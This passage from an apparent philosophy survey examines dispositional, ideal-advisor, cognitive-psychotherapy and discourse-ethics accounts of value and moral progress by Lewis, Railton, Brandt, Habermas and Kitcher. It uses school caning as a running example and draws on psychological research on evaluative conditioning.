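Railton's advisor decides what is good for one person. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) offers an account of value in general. On this account, something of the right category is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis fills in this outline by explaining what valuing is, what sort of thing people can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the connection holds necessarily.

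Lewis begins by separating valuing from ordinary desire. A thoughtful drug addict may desire his euphoria without valuing it, and he may hate himself for the desire and badly want to be rid of it. Lewis concludes that valuing something is desiring to desire it. A young teacher who feels the urge to hit an insolent boy, and wishes she didn't, desires to hit him but does not value it. A person can also value something without desiring it. A teacher may want to want to be patient, yet have no desire to be patient on a bad afternoon.

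Since valuing is a kind of desire, people can value the same things they can desire. For Lewis, these include ways they themselves might be as well as ways the world might be, so being a gentle teacher and living in a country without caning could both be values.

Lewis's ideal conditions are simpler than Firth's or Railton's, consisting only of the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. Lewis thought that people who want to find out whether something is a value should try hard to imagine in vivid detail what it would be like, and then notice whether they desire to desire it. The older generation would have to imagine a school without the cane, including the noise, the slower methods and the children who are no longer afraid. They would not have to be impartial, so a man who imagined the school perfectly but cared only about his own quiet would still be in ideal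 conditions.

On the widest reading, "we" means all of humanity, and something is a value only if everyone would be disposed to value it. On a narrower reading, "we" means the speaker and people who share his dispositions, so something can be a value for one population and not for another. In *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, Egan (2012) calls non-convergence, the possibility that people's dispositions differ, a recurring problem for theories of this type.

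Lewis presents his definition as analytic, or true because of what "value" means. He admits that it is not obviously analytic, which lets him answer Moore's Open Question Argument, since competent speakers can fail to notice what their own words imply. A harder problem is that people might have been disposed to value different things, such as seasickness and petty sleaze, to use his examples. We can deny that these would then have been values, because by "value" we mean what people are actually disposed to value. But those people could use the same argument to deny that the things we value are values. Lewis grants that his theory comes "too close for comfort" to making value depend on whatever dispositions people happen to have. He concedes that, strictly speaking, nothing may deserve the name of value, and that what we are disposed to value deserves it only imperfectly.

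We can use the account to judge a change of values by asking what people were disposed to value before it. Suppose the adults who approved of caning would have wanted to stop wanting it if they had fully imagined a school without it. Then such a school was already a value for them, and the new attitude is better in the clear sense that their grandchildren have come to value something the grandparents were disposed to value all along. Now suppose the grandparents would have imagined everything and still wanted children who misbehave to suffer for it. If the grandchildren have different dispositions, each generation can correctly call its own attitude valuable relative to itself, and the theory provides no further standard for ranking them.

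Lewis's account is also about value, not directly about right and wrong. In his contribution to *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith notes that a theory of rightness would have to be derived from a theory of value together with other premises. For example, valuing schools without beating does not by itself settle whether a teacher who canes a pupil does wrong.

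### Railton on moral change

Railton builds a theory of rightness from his account of individual good. He observes that moral judgement chiefly concerns conduct that affects the interests of more than one person, and that it does not always favour the strongest party. He therefore identifies what is morally right with what is rational from a social point of view, meaning what one would rationally approve of if one had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. The interests that count are those each person's ideal advisor would identify, so they include Lonnie's interest in clear fluids but not his craving for milk.

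Counting interests equally requires some way to compare them across people. Railton proposes asking whether it would matter more to me to have one interest satisfied if I were A or another if I were B. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable answers. A person comparing the school codes would have to ask whether it would matter more to them to be spared the cane if they were the pupil or to have a quiet classroom if they were the teacher. Norms can approximate this standard more or less closely, which suits a test that ranks an old set of values against a new one.

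So far this resembles Campbell's benevolent observer, but Railton differs in claiming that the standard helps to explain history. A builder may explain a roof's collapse by saying that, with such heavy snow, the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight instead of two by six. The "ought" helps to explain the collapse because roofs that fall short of it tend to fall down. Railton argues that societies that neglect some people's interests similarly tend to run into trouble.

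The mechanism begins with a social arrangement, such as a hierarchy or a system of production, that heavily discounts the interests of one group. This creates a potential for unrest, which may stay hidden for a long time. Members may have learned to want only what they can get, or they may be too scattered or frightened to organise. If repression weakens, or the group gains new resources or stops believing that change is impossible, its members and their allies can press for more recognition. Norms then move some way towards counting everyone's interests.

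All of this can happen without anyone first believing that the society is unjust. Railton imagines a society that all its members think is just, although it discounts the interests of some. Low morale, alienation and failing authority can appear in such a society before moral beliefs change, and help to explain why they change later. Protesters may even have conservative aims. Railton draws on historians of revolt to note that long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens their customary entitlements, and that their resistance can still help to produce a new order. He cites rebellions against the feudal estates and later movements for religious freedom, the vote, civil rights and collective bargaining. Such pressure has won concessions in very hierarchical societies as well as in democracies.

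He claims that three broad historical patterns fit this account:

- **Generality.** Tribal peoples often have a single word for their own tribe and for humanity, and do not extend their full obligations to outsiders. As people have gathered into larger units, moral concern has widened with many reversals, and contemporary moral theory rejects any boundary narrower than the species.
- **Humanization.** People once explained moral rules as divine commands, codes of caste honour or principles of cosmic order. Most moral theories now connect them with effects on human interests.
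- **Variation between subjects.** Norms come closest to the standard where almost everyone has similar interests and almost anyone can harm anyone else, as with aggression, theft and broken promises. They lag where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the position of women.

Corporal punishment in schools fits the last pattern. A teacher can hurt a nine-year-old far more easily than the child can hurt the teacher, so on Railton's account we would expect late and patchy reform. WHO's figures on how many pupils still experience it are consistent with that.

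Railton expects at most an uneven long-run trend, and only towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree. Other mechanisms work against inclusion. Plantation slavery in the New World, which he counts among the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever, appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years. He does not endorse a norm just because history produced it, and he calls his own historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". He also concedes that the patterns he describes are too general to decide between his theory and close rivals, such as one that defines a person's good as pleasure. These patterns are therefore weak evidence for his particular standard, although they make it plausible that neglected interests have political effects.

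The main objection to the mechanism is that pressure reflects a group's power to make trouble, while the standard counts everyone equally, so a well-organised group may win more than its share and a group that cannot organise may win nothing. Railton acknowledges this problem for children and future generations. He replies that other people can come to count the interests of these groups among their own, much as a person saving for old age takes account of a future self who cannot yet complain. For example, a mother whose own life goes worse when her son is afraid of school can write to the headmaster, vote and join a campaign.

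This explains how reform on behalf of children is possible, but it weakens the connection with equal treatment. How much a child's interests count will depend on whether an influential adult cares about him and understands what is good for him. Many loving parents sent their children to schools that used the cane, believing that caning would improve them. Their affection may have strengthened support for caning until their beliefs about its effects changed.

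We can still use the mechanism to examine where a moral attitude came from. Railton suggests that people have grounds to doubt an intuition, however firmly they hold it, if neglected interests played no significant part in producing it. There is reason to doubt approval of caning, for example, if it developed among adults who never had to listen to pupils. The same would be true of disapproval that spread only because the government wanted money from foreign donors.

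## Cognitive psychotherapy: Brandt's test for desires and moral codes

Like Railton, Richard Brandt thought that the origin of an attitude could discredit it, but he asked whether a desire would survive if the person repeatedly confronted it with the facts. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), published twenty years after he set out the qualified attitude method. Despite its name, cognitive psychotherapy involves no therapist or clinical treatment. Brandt considered a desire or aversion irrational if it would fade under such reflection, and rational otherwise.

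Brandt wanted to replace talk of goodness with talk of rational desire. He offered a reforming definition, which recommends a new use for a word instead of reporting its existing use. Since he made no claim about what speakers already mean by "good", Moore's Open Question Argument does not directly threaten his definition. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett says Brandt claimed that people can use "rationally desired" to make every identifiable point they now make with "good", and some further points. Sennett complains that Brandt supported this claim with only two examples. R. M. Hare held that moral words prescribe as well as describe, but a report of what someone would want after reflection does not seem to prescribe anything.

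### What the person reflects on, and how

Brandt required only available information, whereas Firth's observer and Railton's ideal advisor know far more than any actual person. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, explains that available information covers what the science of the person's day accepts, factual claims that publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. An available fact is relevant if thinking about it would change the particular desire in question. News so upsetting that it dulled every desire at once would not count as relevant.

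This makes the test more usable, but it also makes the verdict depend on the date. A father in 1900 and his great-grandson might both want to see disobedient children caned, and only the great-grandson's desire might be irrational, because only he could have read the research on caning. Anyone comparing the two generations' values therefore has to decide whose evidence to use. Kawall's distinction between right and justified acts suggests using the later evidence to judge the values and the earlier evidence to judge the father.

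Brandt's instructions about repetition, vividness and timing reflect his view of how desires change. A smoker who reads once that cigarettes cause cancer will probably go on wanting them. The fact is more likely to affect him if he repeatedly pictures the hospital ward in detail as he reaches for the packet, so that he comes to connect the illness with cigarettes.

The reflection must also be value-free, so the person may not rely on someone's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, or artificially induced states such as relaxation. Sennett explains that Brandt saw each of these as a way for somebody's values to influence the result. If a father stopped wanting to see children caned because a headmaster he admired called it barbaric, the change would be due to his admiration rather than the facts.

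### How people learn desires, and four ways they go wrong

Brandt relied on theories of conditioning, which hold that people acquire many likes and dislikes by association. Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives the example of an infant who associates nurture with condensed milk and grows into an adult who craves condensed milk to the exclusion of friendship. People also generalize from one thing to others that resemble it.

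Piper lists three ways associations can weaken. In counterconditioning, something unpleasant replaces the pleasant thing that produced a liking. In inhibition, the pleasant thing stops appearing and the liking fades. Psychologists who study likes and dislikes call this extinction. In discrimination, the most important of the three for Brandt, people remind themselves how the thing in front of them differs from what they originally liked or feared. For example, a woman whose parents disapproved of play may be unable to relax as an adult. If she repeatedly notices that nobody will punish her now, she may lose her aversion to relaxing.

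Brandt identified four kinds of mistaken desire that reflection should weaken:

- Desires that depend on false beliefs. A man sets his heart on becoming a priest because he thinks his late mother wanted it, although she never did.
- Desires that a culture instils and that experience of the thing itself would not have produced. A girl picks up contempt for manual work from her parents' tone of voice.
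- Desires that generalize from untypical examples. A man dislikes all dogs because one bit him when he was four.
- Desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. A woman who grew up poor goes on hoarding money long after she has become rich.

Approval of caning could involve more than one of these mistakes. Many adults learned to approve of it from their culture, and a teacher may also be generalizing from one insolent boy who seemed to reform after being caned.

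### One father's wish

Brandt applied his test to intrinsic desires, which persist when a person disregards the probable consequences. Suppose a father wants his son to feel pain when the boy disobeys. To find out whether this desire is intrinsic, the father has to ask whether he would still want the boy to suffer if it did not improve his behaviour. If not, he wants the pain only as a means to obedience, and the weak evidence that beating improves conduct may be enough to change his mind.

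If he would still want it, he collects the available facts, including studies that link beating with aggression and anxiety, what children say about the fear and shame, and how he came to have the wish. Perhaps his father used to beat him and then comfort him, so he learned to associate pain with forgiveness. He goes over these facts when his son has just disobeyed, because that is when the wish is strongest, and he pictures the boy's face instead of a statistic. He reminds himself that the comfort he valued was separate from the blows that came before it. He is not allowed to have a pastor tell him that beating is wicked.

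The wish may weaken after some weeks. If it does, it was irrational by Brandt's definition even before he began reflecting, because the test is what would happen to the wish under reflection. If the wish would stay just as strong, it is rational, however ugly other people find it.

Piper compares this with John Stuart Mill's idea that an informed majority can identify the higher pleasures. On what she calls the elite interpretation, the majority recognises pleasures that are already higher, while on the democratic interpretation its choice makes them higher. She thinks Mill held the elite view of pleasures and Brandt the democratic view of desires, which means that passing Brandt's test is what makes a desire rational.

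### From desires to moral codes

For Brandt, a society's moral code consists largely of its members' desires and feelings. Under a code against beating children, people are averse to doing it, feel guilty if they do, and disapprove of others who do. Adults have to teach such a code, so a person can ask whether she wants her society to teach it. A code is justified to her if, after cognitive psychotherapy, she would support it over any other code or none for a society in which she expected to spend her life. Brandt proposed to call an act wrong if any code that all fully rational people would support in this way would prohibit it.

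The same test applies to a change of moral code. Suppose a grandmother who approved of caning in 1960 confronts her desires with the facts and then compares the old code with the new one. She thinks about noise in the classroom, the cost of training teachers in other methods, and whether her grandchildren will be afraid of school. If she would support the new code, the change is an improvement by the standard of her own corrected desires.

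Her choice will partly depend on how much she cares about other people's children. In his 1963 lecture, Brandt assumed a normal degree of concern for others, but in 1979 he had to argue that benevolent desires are rational and would survive the procedure. Piper argues that an agent would choose the utilitarian code Brandt favoured mainly because she was already benevolent, not because she had undergone cognitive psychotherapy. A selfish person would still have reason to support a code that protected him from assault, but a selfish adult without children gains little from a rule against beating pupils. Piper's objection is therefore strongest for rules that protect people who cannot protect themselves.

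### Different ways to picture the same facts

The instruction to picture the facts vividly seems to depend on there being one right way to do it. Velleman objected that people can represent the same fact in different ways, with different effects on their desires. The father can describe a beating to himself in words, imagine it from the doorway, or imagine it from the boy's position bent over a desk, and each representation may be accurate and vivid. If one would end his wish and another would strengthen it, there is no single answer to what he would want after picturing the facts vividly. A theorist could insist on the boy's position because it reveals what matters most, but that is a value judgement, and Brandt wanted to exclude those.

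Brandt could ask the father to use every accurate representation in turn, although the order might affect where his desires settled. Brandt could also call a desire irrational only if it would fade under every adequate representation. This would give a definite answer, but more desires would pass the test.

Persuasion research suggests that vividness does not always make information more effective. Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, presented messages on two social issues as if they were incidental, so people had little reason to pay attention. Messages with colourful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors were less memorable and less persuasive than plain ones. Brandt's procedure requires close attention, so the finding does not refute his view, but it makes the effects of vividness harder to predict.

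Allan Gibbard argued in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly imagining facts can also destroy harmless desires. Someone who vividly imagined what was happening in the other diners' digestive tracts might lose all desire to eat in company. These facts are publicly available, so by Brandt's definition the desire to eat with friends would be irrational. But losing that desire seems like a misfortune rather than the correction of a mistake. Similarly, an official who dwelt on everything bribes could buy might lose his wish to stay honest.

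Brandt could reply that the disgust would wear off with more repetition, as medical students get used to dissection. This is plausible for many people, but if someone's disgust would never wear off, Brandt would have to accept that that person's desire for company was irrational.

### Desires that survive the facts

Brandt accepted that people may learn some desires so firmly in early childhood that nothing extinguishes them, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. His examples include a compulsive eater who knows the dangers and an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends but cannot stop drinking. Sennett argues that insisting these people have not really appreciated the facts is speculation at best and begs the question at worst.

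Piper adds that Brandt's definition of relevance is circular. Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire only if it affects that desire. If medical articles about liver damage don't affect a drinker's desire for oblivion, they are irrelevant to it, and nobody can criticise the drinker for ignoring relevant information.

Brandt's best reply is that acting on a rational desire can still be irrational. The alcoholic may also want his family back, and if that desire survives reflection and outweighs his desire to drink, it would be irrational for him to drink. This reply is less helpful for moral codes. If many people in the older generation deeply wished to see disobedient children suffer, and no competing desire outweighed that wish, the procedure could justify the old code to them.

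Sennett suggests adding a third category. Desires that reflection would weaken are irrational, desires that it would create or strengthen are rational, and desires that it would leave untouched are non-rational. The father's stubborn wish would then not count as rational just because it survived reflection. But Sennett points out that there might then be no rational desires at all, which would leave little on which to base a moral code.

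Norman Daniels made a related criticism in *Can Cognitive Psychotherapy Reconcile Reason and Desire?* (1983). He thought Brandt's procedure was too weak to remove some clearly mistaken desires and, as Sennett reports, suggested using more powerful techniques on those. But someone would first have to decide which desires were clearly mistaken, and Brandt had designed the procedure to answer that question.

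Daniels also argued that Brandt could not consistently meet two of his own requirements for ethics. The first is that moral justification must rest on facts and logic alone. The second is that a moral code must appeal to a person's actual or rational desires, so that it does not alienate her. The grandmother, for example, grew up in a country where teachers used the cane, and this shaped what she wants. If those desires survive cognitive psychotherapy, a code that appeals to them rests partly on what her society happened to teach her. If a stronger procedure removed everything her society had taught her, she might not recognise the remaining desires as her own.

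### Why would fading show that a desire was irrational?

Brandt worried that his test might count too many desires as irrational. If people reminded themselves often enough how the things they like differ from the things that first gave them pleasure, they could conceivably weaken almost any learned desire, including a liking for Christmas carols or affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that such reflection would actually diminish it. Piper replies that this distinction fails, because what "would actually" happen under imagined conditions is just another thing we conceive. Her reply is unconvincing, because we can conceive of a pebble dissolving in water while knowing that it would not and that sugar would. Her point about evidence is stronger. Without trying the procedure, Brandt could only predict which desires would fade, and his moral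 theory depends heavily on a prediction about benevolence.

Even if the predictions were correct, one could ask why a desire's fading reveals a fault in it. Sennett points out that drugs, conditioning and psychoanalysis can also change desires without showing that those desires were irrational. He also doubts that Brandt isolated the effect of information, because many of the therapies Brandt drew on combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis. Piper concludes that Brandt distinguished psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones.

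In *Brandt's Notion of Therapeutic Agency* (2000), Connie Rosati examined the kind of agency the procedure involves. One worry is that a father whose wish disappears after fifty rehearsals may not have decided anything, and may just have lost the wish, as people lose the taste for a food that once made them ill. It would be different if he had come to see his son's fear as a reason not to want him beaten. Brandt's best defence is the practical point that people usually become less willing to act on a desire when they learn that they have it only because they have not thought clearly about its object.

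Moral realists may object to excluding values from the reflection. Nicholas Sturgeon, who criticised Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Moral Empiricism* (1982), held that moral facts can help explain what people observe. On such a view, banning moral beliefs may keep out relevant truths, such as that beating children is cruel. But if the procedure admitted moral beliefs, the father could go over his belief that disobedience deserves pain, and each side would use its own moral view to confirm that view.

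### Do learned likes and dislikes fade?

Psychologists have studied a simple form of the learning Brandt had in mind. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something neutral because it repeatedly appears with something they already like or dislike. Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, or about half a standard deviation. To test for extinction after conditioning, researchers present the once-neutral thing alone and see whether the new feeling fades.

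In an early experiment, feelings acquired by association did not fade. Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988), in *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, asked 32 students to rate photographs of faces from −100 to +100. The students then saw neutral faces ten times each, followed by faces they liked, disliked or felt neutral about. In one group, the average rating of neutral faces shown before liked ones rose from about 5 to about 25, and it was still about 25 after the students had seen those neutral faces alone five times. Differences in the ratings remained two months later.

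Later evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found that extinction weakened conditioning effects, though they remained substantial. In *The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning*, Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues (2020) reported seven preregistered studies with 1,071 participants. Participants pressed keys that linked neutral items, such as invented brand names, to pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The effects were large for items linked directly to the pictures (d = 1.25) and for items linked only through another item (d = 0.93). Extinction changed these effects by only 0.02 and 0.06 respectively. Counterconditioning may have slightly weakened the indirect effects (d = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.41 to 0.01).

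Other experiments did find some fading. In *Neural underpinnings of preferential pain learning and the modulatory role of fear*, participants' dislike of the pain cue and the tone cue shrank during extinction, but only the tone cue's ratings returned to their starting level. *Loneliness and the persistence of fear* reports that people's liking for images paired with positive pictures was lower two weeks after extinction than right after learning, although the passage of time might explain part of the change.

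All these extinction procedures remove the original pairing, whereas Brandt's procedure has people reflect on information. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people formed a good impression of a fictional person and reversed it when they received contradictory information. Instructions can also change a conditioned liking, though direct experience often works better. These findings are easier to explain if likes and dislikes depend partly on beliefs, which facts can correct. But Hughes and colleagues suggest their participants may have kept believing an item was good after the beliefs that led them to that conclusion were no longer true.

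The most recent meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), tests whether new pairings can change attitudes and behaviour. Across 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants, the average effect was small (g = 0.21, on a scale similar to d). It was smaller when researchers measured it after a delay, and there was some evidence of publication bias. Because these interventions used pairing rather than reflection on facts, the analysis offers only indirect evidence about Brandt's procedure.

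A liking for an invented brand name, formed in half an hour, also differs greatly from a father's attitude to punishment. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists the relevance of such learning to everyday life among the field's most important open questions. The father's attitude has had decades to take hold, which may make it harder to change. But it also depends on many beliefs about children and discipline, so there are more possible errors for the facts to correct.

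Brandt counted desires that resist extinction as rational, so they do not refute his definition. But because of them, his test may rule out fewer desires than his four kinds of mistake suggest. If approval of caning is mostly a conditioned feeling, many members of the older generation could still approve of it after learning the facts. Brandt's test might then justify the new code only to people who had approved of caning because of beliefs that the facts would correct.

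## Idealized discussion among everyone affected

Brandt's grandmother tests her desires alone. She may think about what caning does to other people's children, but none of them can object to her conclusion. Other philosophers make the idealized judge a group and ask which moral rules people would accept if they discussed them under good conditions.

### Habermas's conditions

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas developed the best-known version in the 1980s and called it discourse ethics. His discourse principle holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, where people argue about what they ought to do. His principle of universalization adds that they must all be able to accept the likely consequences for everyone's interests if people generally followed the norm. Even if most adults supported a rule permitting caning,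 it would therefore be valid only if the pupils could also accept what it does to them.

Anyone who can speak and act may join the discussion, make or question any claim, and express any wish or need. Nobody may use threats, force or rank to stop them, and only the better argument may change anyone's mind. A school that canes pupils for insolence can't meet these conditions, because a pupil who expects to be caned for what he says will not speak freely about caning.

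Habermas thought that people who argue sincerely already presuppose these conditions. For example, a headmaster who kept the pupils out of the room would be misusing the word "convinced" if he said he had convinced the whole school that caning was right. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) contrasts this with Philip Kitcher's view. Kitcher's conditions closely resemble Habermas's, but he expects people to keep revising their idea of a good moral conversation without ever reaching a final version.

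### Kitcher's ideal conversation

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, a summary of his 2011 book, Kitcher (2012) starts from a conjecture about how ethics began. Early humans could live in groups because they adjusted to one another's wishes, but they did so unreliably, and he calls the lapses "altruism failures". Small bands talked over the resulting quarrels and agreed on rules, probably about sharing and violence first. Kitcher therefore sees ethics as a social technology that progresses as transport does, by solving the problems of existing arrangements rather than by approaching a perfect final state.

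Kitcher turned this into a method in *Moral Progress* (2021), his Munich lectures. Kellogg (2022), in his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, lists its eleven principles, and four of them make up the test:

- A situation is provisionally problematic if some person or group resents the fact that the accepted moral framework permits it.
- An ideal conversation represents the perspective of every stakeholder, considers only proposals and judgements consistent with the best available information, and has participants who are "mutually engaged".
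- A proposal is a justified resolution if an ideal conversation would endorse the move from the problematic situation to the proposed one.
- A change is progressive if it would last through an indefinite sequence of justified resolutions.

Suppose pupils complain about being caned, and an ideal conversation would endorse a ban. The ban is then a justified resolution, but it is progressive only if later ideal conversations would keep it. If teachers turned to public humiliation instead, a later conversation might forbid that too without bringing back the cane, and the ban would still be progressive. Any claim of progress is partly a prediction, because nobody can observe an indefinite sequence of conversations.

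Like Brandt, Kitcher requires only the information available at the time, so what counts as a justified resolution can depend on when the discussion takes place. Requiring a change to last partly corrects for this, because later participants will know more.

### What mutual engagement requires

Kitcher says a conversation goes wrong if participants are mistaken about nature, the effects of actions on others, or what others want. They must also understand how those wants would change if everyone knew what everyone else wanted. He counts belief in a transcendent being who issues commands as a mistake about nature, so a parent could not defend caning a child by citing scripture. Religious readers will say that this settles a disputed question before the conversation starts.

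The participants must also respond to what they learn. They first set aside desires, such as a teacher's enjoyment of cruelty, that conflict with moral rules they already share. Each then gives some priority to satisfying the others' wants, which Kitcher calls primitive mirroring. For example, the teacher gives weight to a boy's wish not to be afraid, and the boy gives weight to her wish for enough quiet to teach ninety pupils.

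Some conflicts will remain, and extended mirroring brings in the reactions of third parties. A quiet girl whom the boy torments may want him stopped but be horrified when the teacher beats him. Her father may think she is too forgiving, and other parents may think the father is too harsh. Each participant needs what Kitcher calls a scheme of balancing, a way to weigh all these reactions. If they still disagree, they explain their schemes to one another and ask how well each scheme responds to everyone's predicament.

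When a disagreement depends on unsettled facts, Kitcher allows groups to try out different answers. Each side can tolerate the other's answer if it accepts that this answer would be right if the other side's factual beliefs were true. For example, some schools might stop caning while others continued, and the schools could compare results. But Kitcher requires that people take part in such experiments willingly, and the children in the caning schools might not have agreed to.

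### Slavery, women's opportunities and same-sex love

Kitcher uses three historical changes as his main cases. For abolition, he examines the journal of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did so, felt uneasy, and discussed his doubts with other Quakers over the following months. He devoted most of his adult life to opposing slavery, and argued with its defenders about what the Bible required.

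Kitcher contrasts Woolman's case with Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, which began when Röntgen saw a screen fluoresce. Woolman had observed only what thousands of his contemporaries had also observed. His unease about helping to sell an enslaved woman was not enough to show that the sale was wrong, since other people felt no unease about such sales, and he became confident only through discussion. That discussion was badly flawed, because it excluded enslaved people and relied on religious authority. Even Woolman's journal doesn't portray any enslaved person as a full individual. An ideal conversation would include the woman, and the other participants would have to give weight to her wishes.

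The conversation about women's opportunities may never start. Kitcher uses the term "false consciousness" for situations in which a society reserves some ways of life for one group, although members of another group could pursue them profitably, and at least some of those excluded accept the restriction. If all of them accept it, nobody complains, so Kitcher wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even without complaints. According to Testini's (2024) review, *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*, his main tool for this is the kind of social experiment that John Stuart Mill and Harriet Taylor proposed, in which people try ways of living that convention denies them.

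The third change is from condemning all sex between people of the same sex to judging relationships by the attitudes the partners express, whatever their sex. Kitcher's information condition would exclude an appeal to divine prohibition, and mutual engagement would require others to give weight to two men's wish to share a life. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* reports that he regards all three changes as progress, and that this one was exceptionally fast.

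### Is a change better because the group would endorse it?

Kitcher rejects the moral realist's account of progress, which he calls the Discovery View. He holds that moral truths are whatever remains stable as people make progress. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* interprets this as "pure proceduralism", a term adapted from Rawls. A procedure is pure in this sense if following it makes the result right, rather than only making a right result likely. This is the constitutive reading of the test, with the outcome of a conversation as the standard.

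The paper objects that the function Kitcher assigns to ethics seems too prudential. If people invented moral rules because quarrels made group life unpleasant, they have a reason to want a procedure for settling quarrels, but that reason does not explain why the procedure's results are morally better. Someone who condemns caning usually means more than that it causes friction. Kitcher can answer that asking how to live together is a better question than asking what is good in itself. The paper replies that this answer works only for people who already think morality is about satisfying human preferences.

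Testini adds that the procedure already seems to assume that everyone has an equal right to take part, which is a moral judgement. A headmaster who denies that pupils have this right would not accept the verdict of a discussion that includes them as equals.

### What people can report about themselves

The main advantage of a group is that its members can report harms no one else has noticed. A pupil might explain he stopped asking questions because his teacher mistook a question for insolence. A teacher might say she canes some children against her wishes because the headmaster counts her punishments. Neither fact appears in the research on caning, and even an imaginative outsider could easily miss both.

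Firth's observer would not need these reports, since he already knows everything, but anyone who applies Firth's test has to guess what the observer knows. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that in practice, being told by other people is almost always the only way to learn that something is morally wrong. A group can also protect individuals in a way that Campbell's benevolent observer does not. He might decide that the quiet of eighty-nine pupils outweighs the misery of one, whereas Habermas's principle requires that the one miserable pupil could accept the rule too.

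But people can report only the harms they recognize, and a pupil who has known only schools that use the cane may think that fear is part of learning and not complain. The paper argues that Kitcher's theory can correct some of this silence. If the pupil falsely believes that children cannot learn without beatings, the information condition removes the mistake. But if nobody complains and nobody has the facts wrong, Kitcher cannot say that there is an undiscovered moral truth for a review to find. He also cannot condemn the pupil's attitude just because it came from an oppressive school, since an attitude with a bad origin might still survive a better discussion.

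The paper concludes that Kitcher's theory gives no reason to conduct reviews when no one has complained. That seems too strong, because participants who knew how often people had accepted restrictions that they or their children later resented could reasonably agree to regular reviews as a precaution. Kitcher already offers at least part of this answer, since he measures the urgency of a review by the suffering and confinement that would result if the orthodox view turned out to be unwarranted.

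### Speaking for those who cannot take part

Under Habermas's conditions, anyone who can speak and act may join the discussion, which leaves out infants and animals. A nine-year-old can say that the cane frightens him, and a four-year-old may be able to say that it hurts, but the four-year-old cannot argue about the rules of a school. Kitcher requires the conversation to represent stakeholders' perspectives, so someone else can present those of infants and animals. But his method begins when an individual or group resents what the moral framework permits. A donkey that suffers from a beating can't resent a moral framework, so a person has to complain on its behalf.

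Kitcher says that the conversation should include all human beings, even those not yet born. No actual discussion could do this, so he proposes smaller ones among people with different backgrounds and ways of life. According to Justice Everywhere, he thinks that representing future generations takes moral imagination, which education should develop, and he praised France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as a good start. Such assemblies cannot include future people, and neither can deliberative polls, which survey random samples of people before and after discussion.

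Much of the group's advantage disappears once someone speaks for another. A mother can describe her small son's nightmares, but she may also want him to succeed at a strict school, and he can't correct her. Former pupils can report what caning was like, although their memories may have softened. People who will be born in a century can't report anything, and their wishes may depend on the decision under discussion. Their representative has to imagine what they would say, as Smith's spectator or Firth's observer would. Several representatives with different interests can at least check one another's guesses.

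Kitcher's wording covers future humans but not animals, so a theorist who wants to include donkeys must add them. The conditions can also conflict. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, raises concerns about the tension between including everyone and requiring virtuous participants. A headmaster who despises his pupils is a stakeholder, but he is not mutually engaged. The theorist can imagine a more sympathetic headmaster in his place, but the actual headmaster may deny that this person speaks for him.

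### Conversation or struggle?

*Moral Progress* also prints three replies to Kitcher's lectures: Amia Srinivasan's "The Limits of Conversation", Susan Neiman's "Progress, Regress, and Power", and Rahel Jaeggi's "Progress as the Dynamics of Crisis". Kellogg reports that the commentators question how Kitcher's method can reflect the fierce conflicts that brought about change. One of them writes that the history of much moral progress is "a history of power", in which dominant groups used power against the oppressed until the oppressed seized some of it.

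The American campaign for women's suffrage supports this objection, because nobody invited the suffragists to an open-minded discussion. After officials in St Louis refused to register Virginia Minor to vote in 1872, she appealed to the Supreme Court, where nine male justices ruled against her. Women won a constitutional right to vote only in 1920, after decades of campaigning and a wartime surge of women into paid work that had undercut claims that they were too delicate.

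Jaeggi had earlier discussed moral progress as part of a broader account of social change. Public Seminar's *2016 Heuss Lecture* (2016) describes her view that societies change in response to crises, and that we can tell whether a change is progress only from the form of the process. If a government banned caning because too many pupils were running away, and schools then expelled the runaways, the crisis would have moved elsewhere. On Jaeggi's account, that might count against calling the ban progress. Kitcher could reach a similar verdict by including the expelled pupils in the conversation.

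According to Kellogg, Kitcher treats the suffragists' exclusion as a correctable error. He thinks better methods could have made past progress faster, steadier and more thorough. He had already described the debate over slavery as a flawed conversation between people with unequal power.

His definitions also give a more direct answer, because they separate what causes a change from what shows it to be an improvement. A change can pass the test if the people in an ideal conversation would endorse it, even if a war or a riot brought it about. The Union's victory in the American Civil War helped to end slavery, but a Confederate victory would not have shown that slavery was better. Power helped both to establish and to abolish slavery in the New World, so we cannot learn from a history of power alone which change was the improvement.

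This answer protects the standard but weakens Kitcher's evidence for it. He claims to learn what an ideal conversation is like from clear cases of progress, and says an approximation to it emerges if we "compress the history, collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes". If those cases were mainly struggles, leaving out the fighting may describe a conversation that never took place. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* therefore treats whether the cases followed a single method as an open empirical question.

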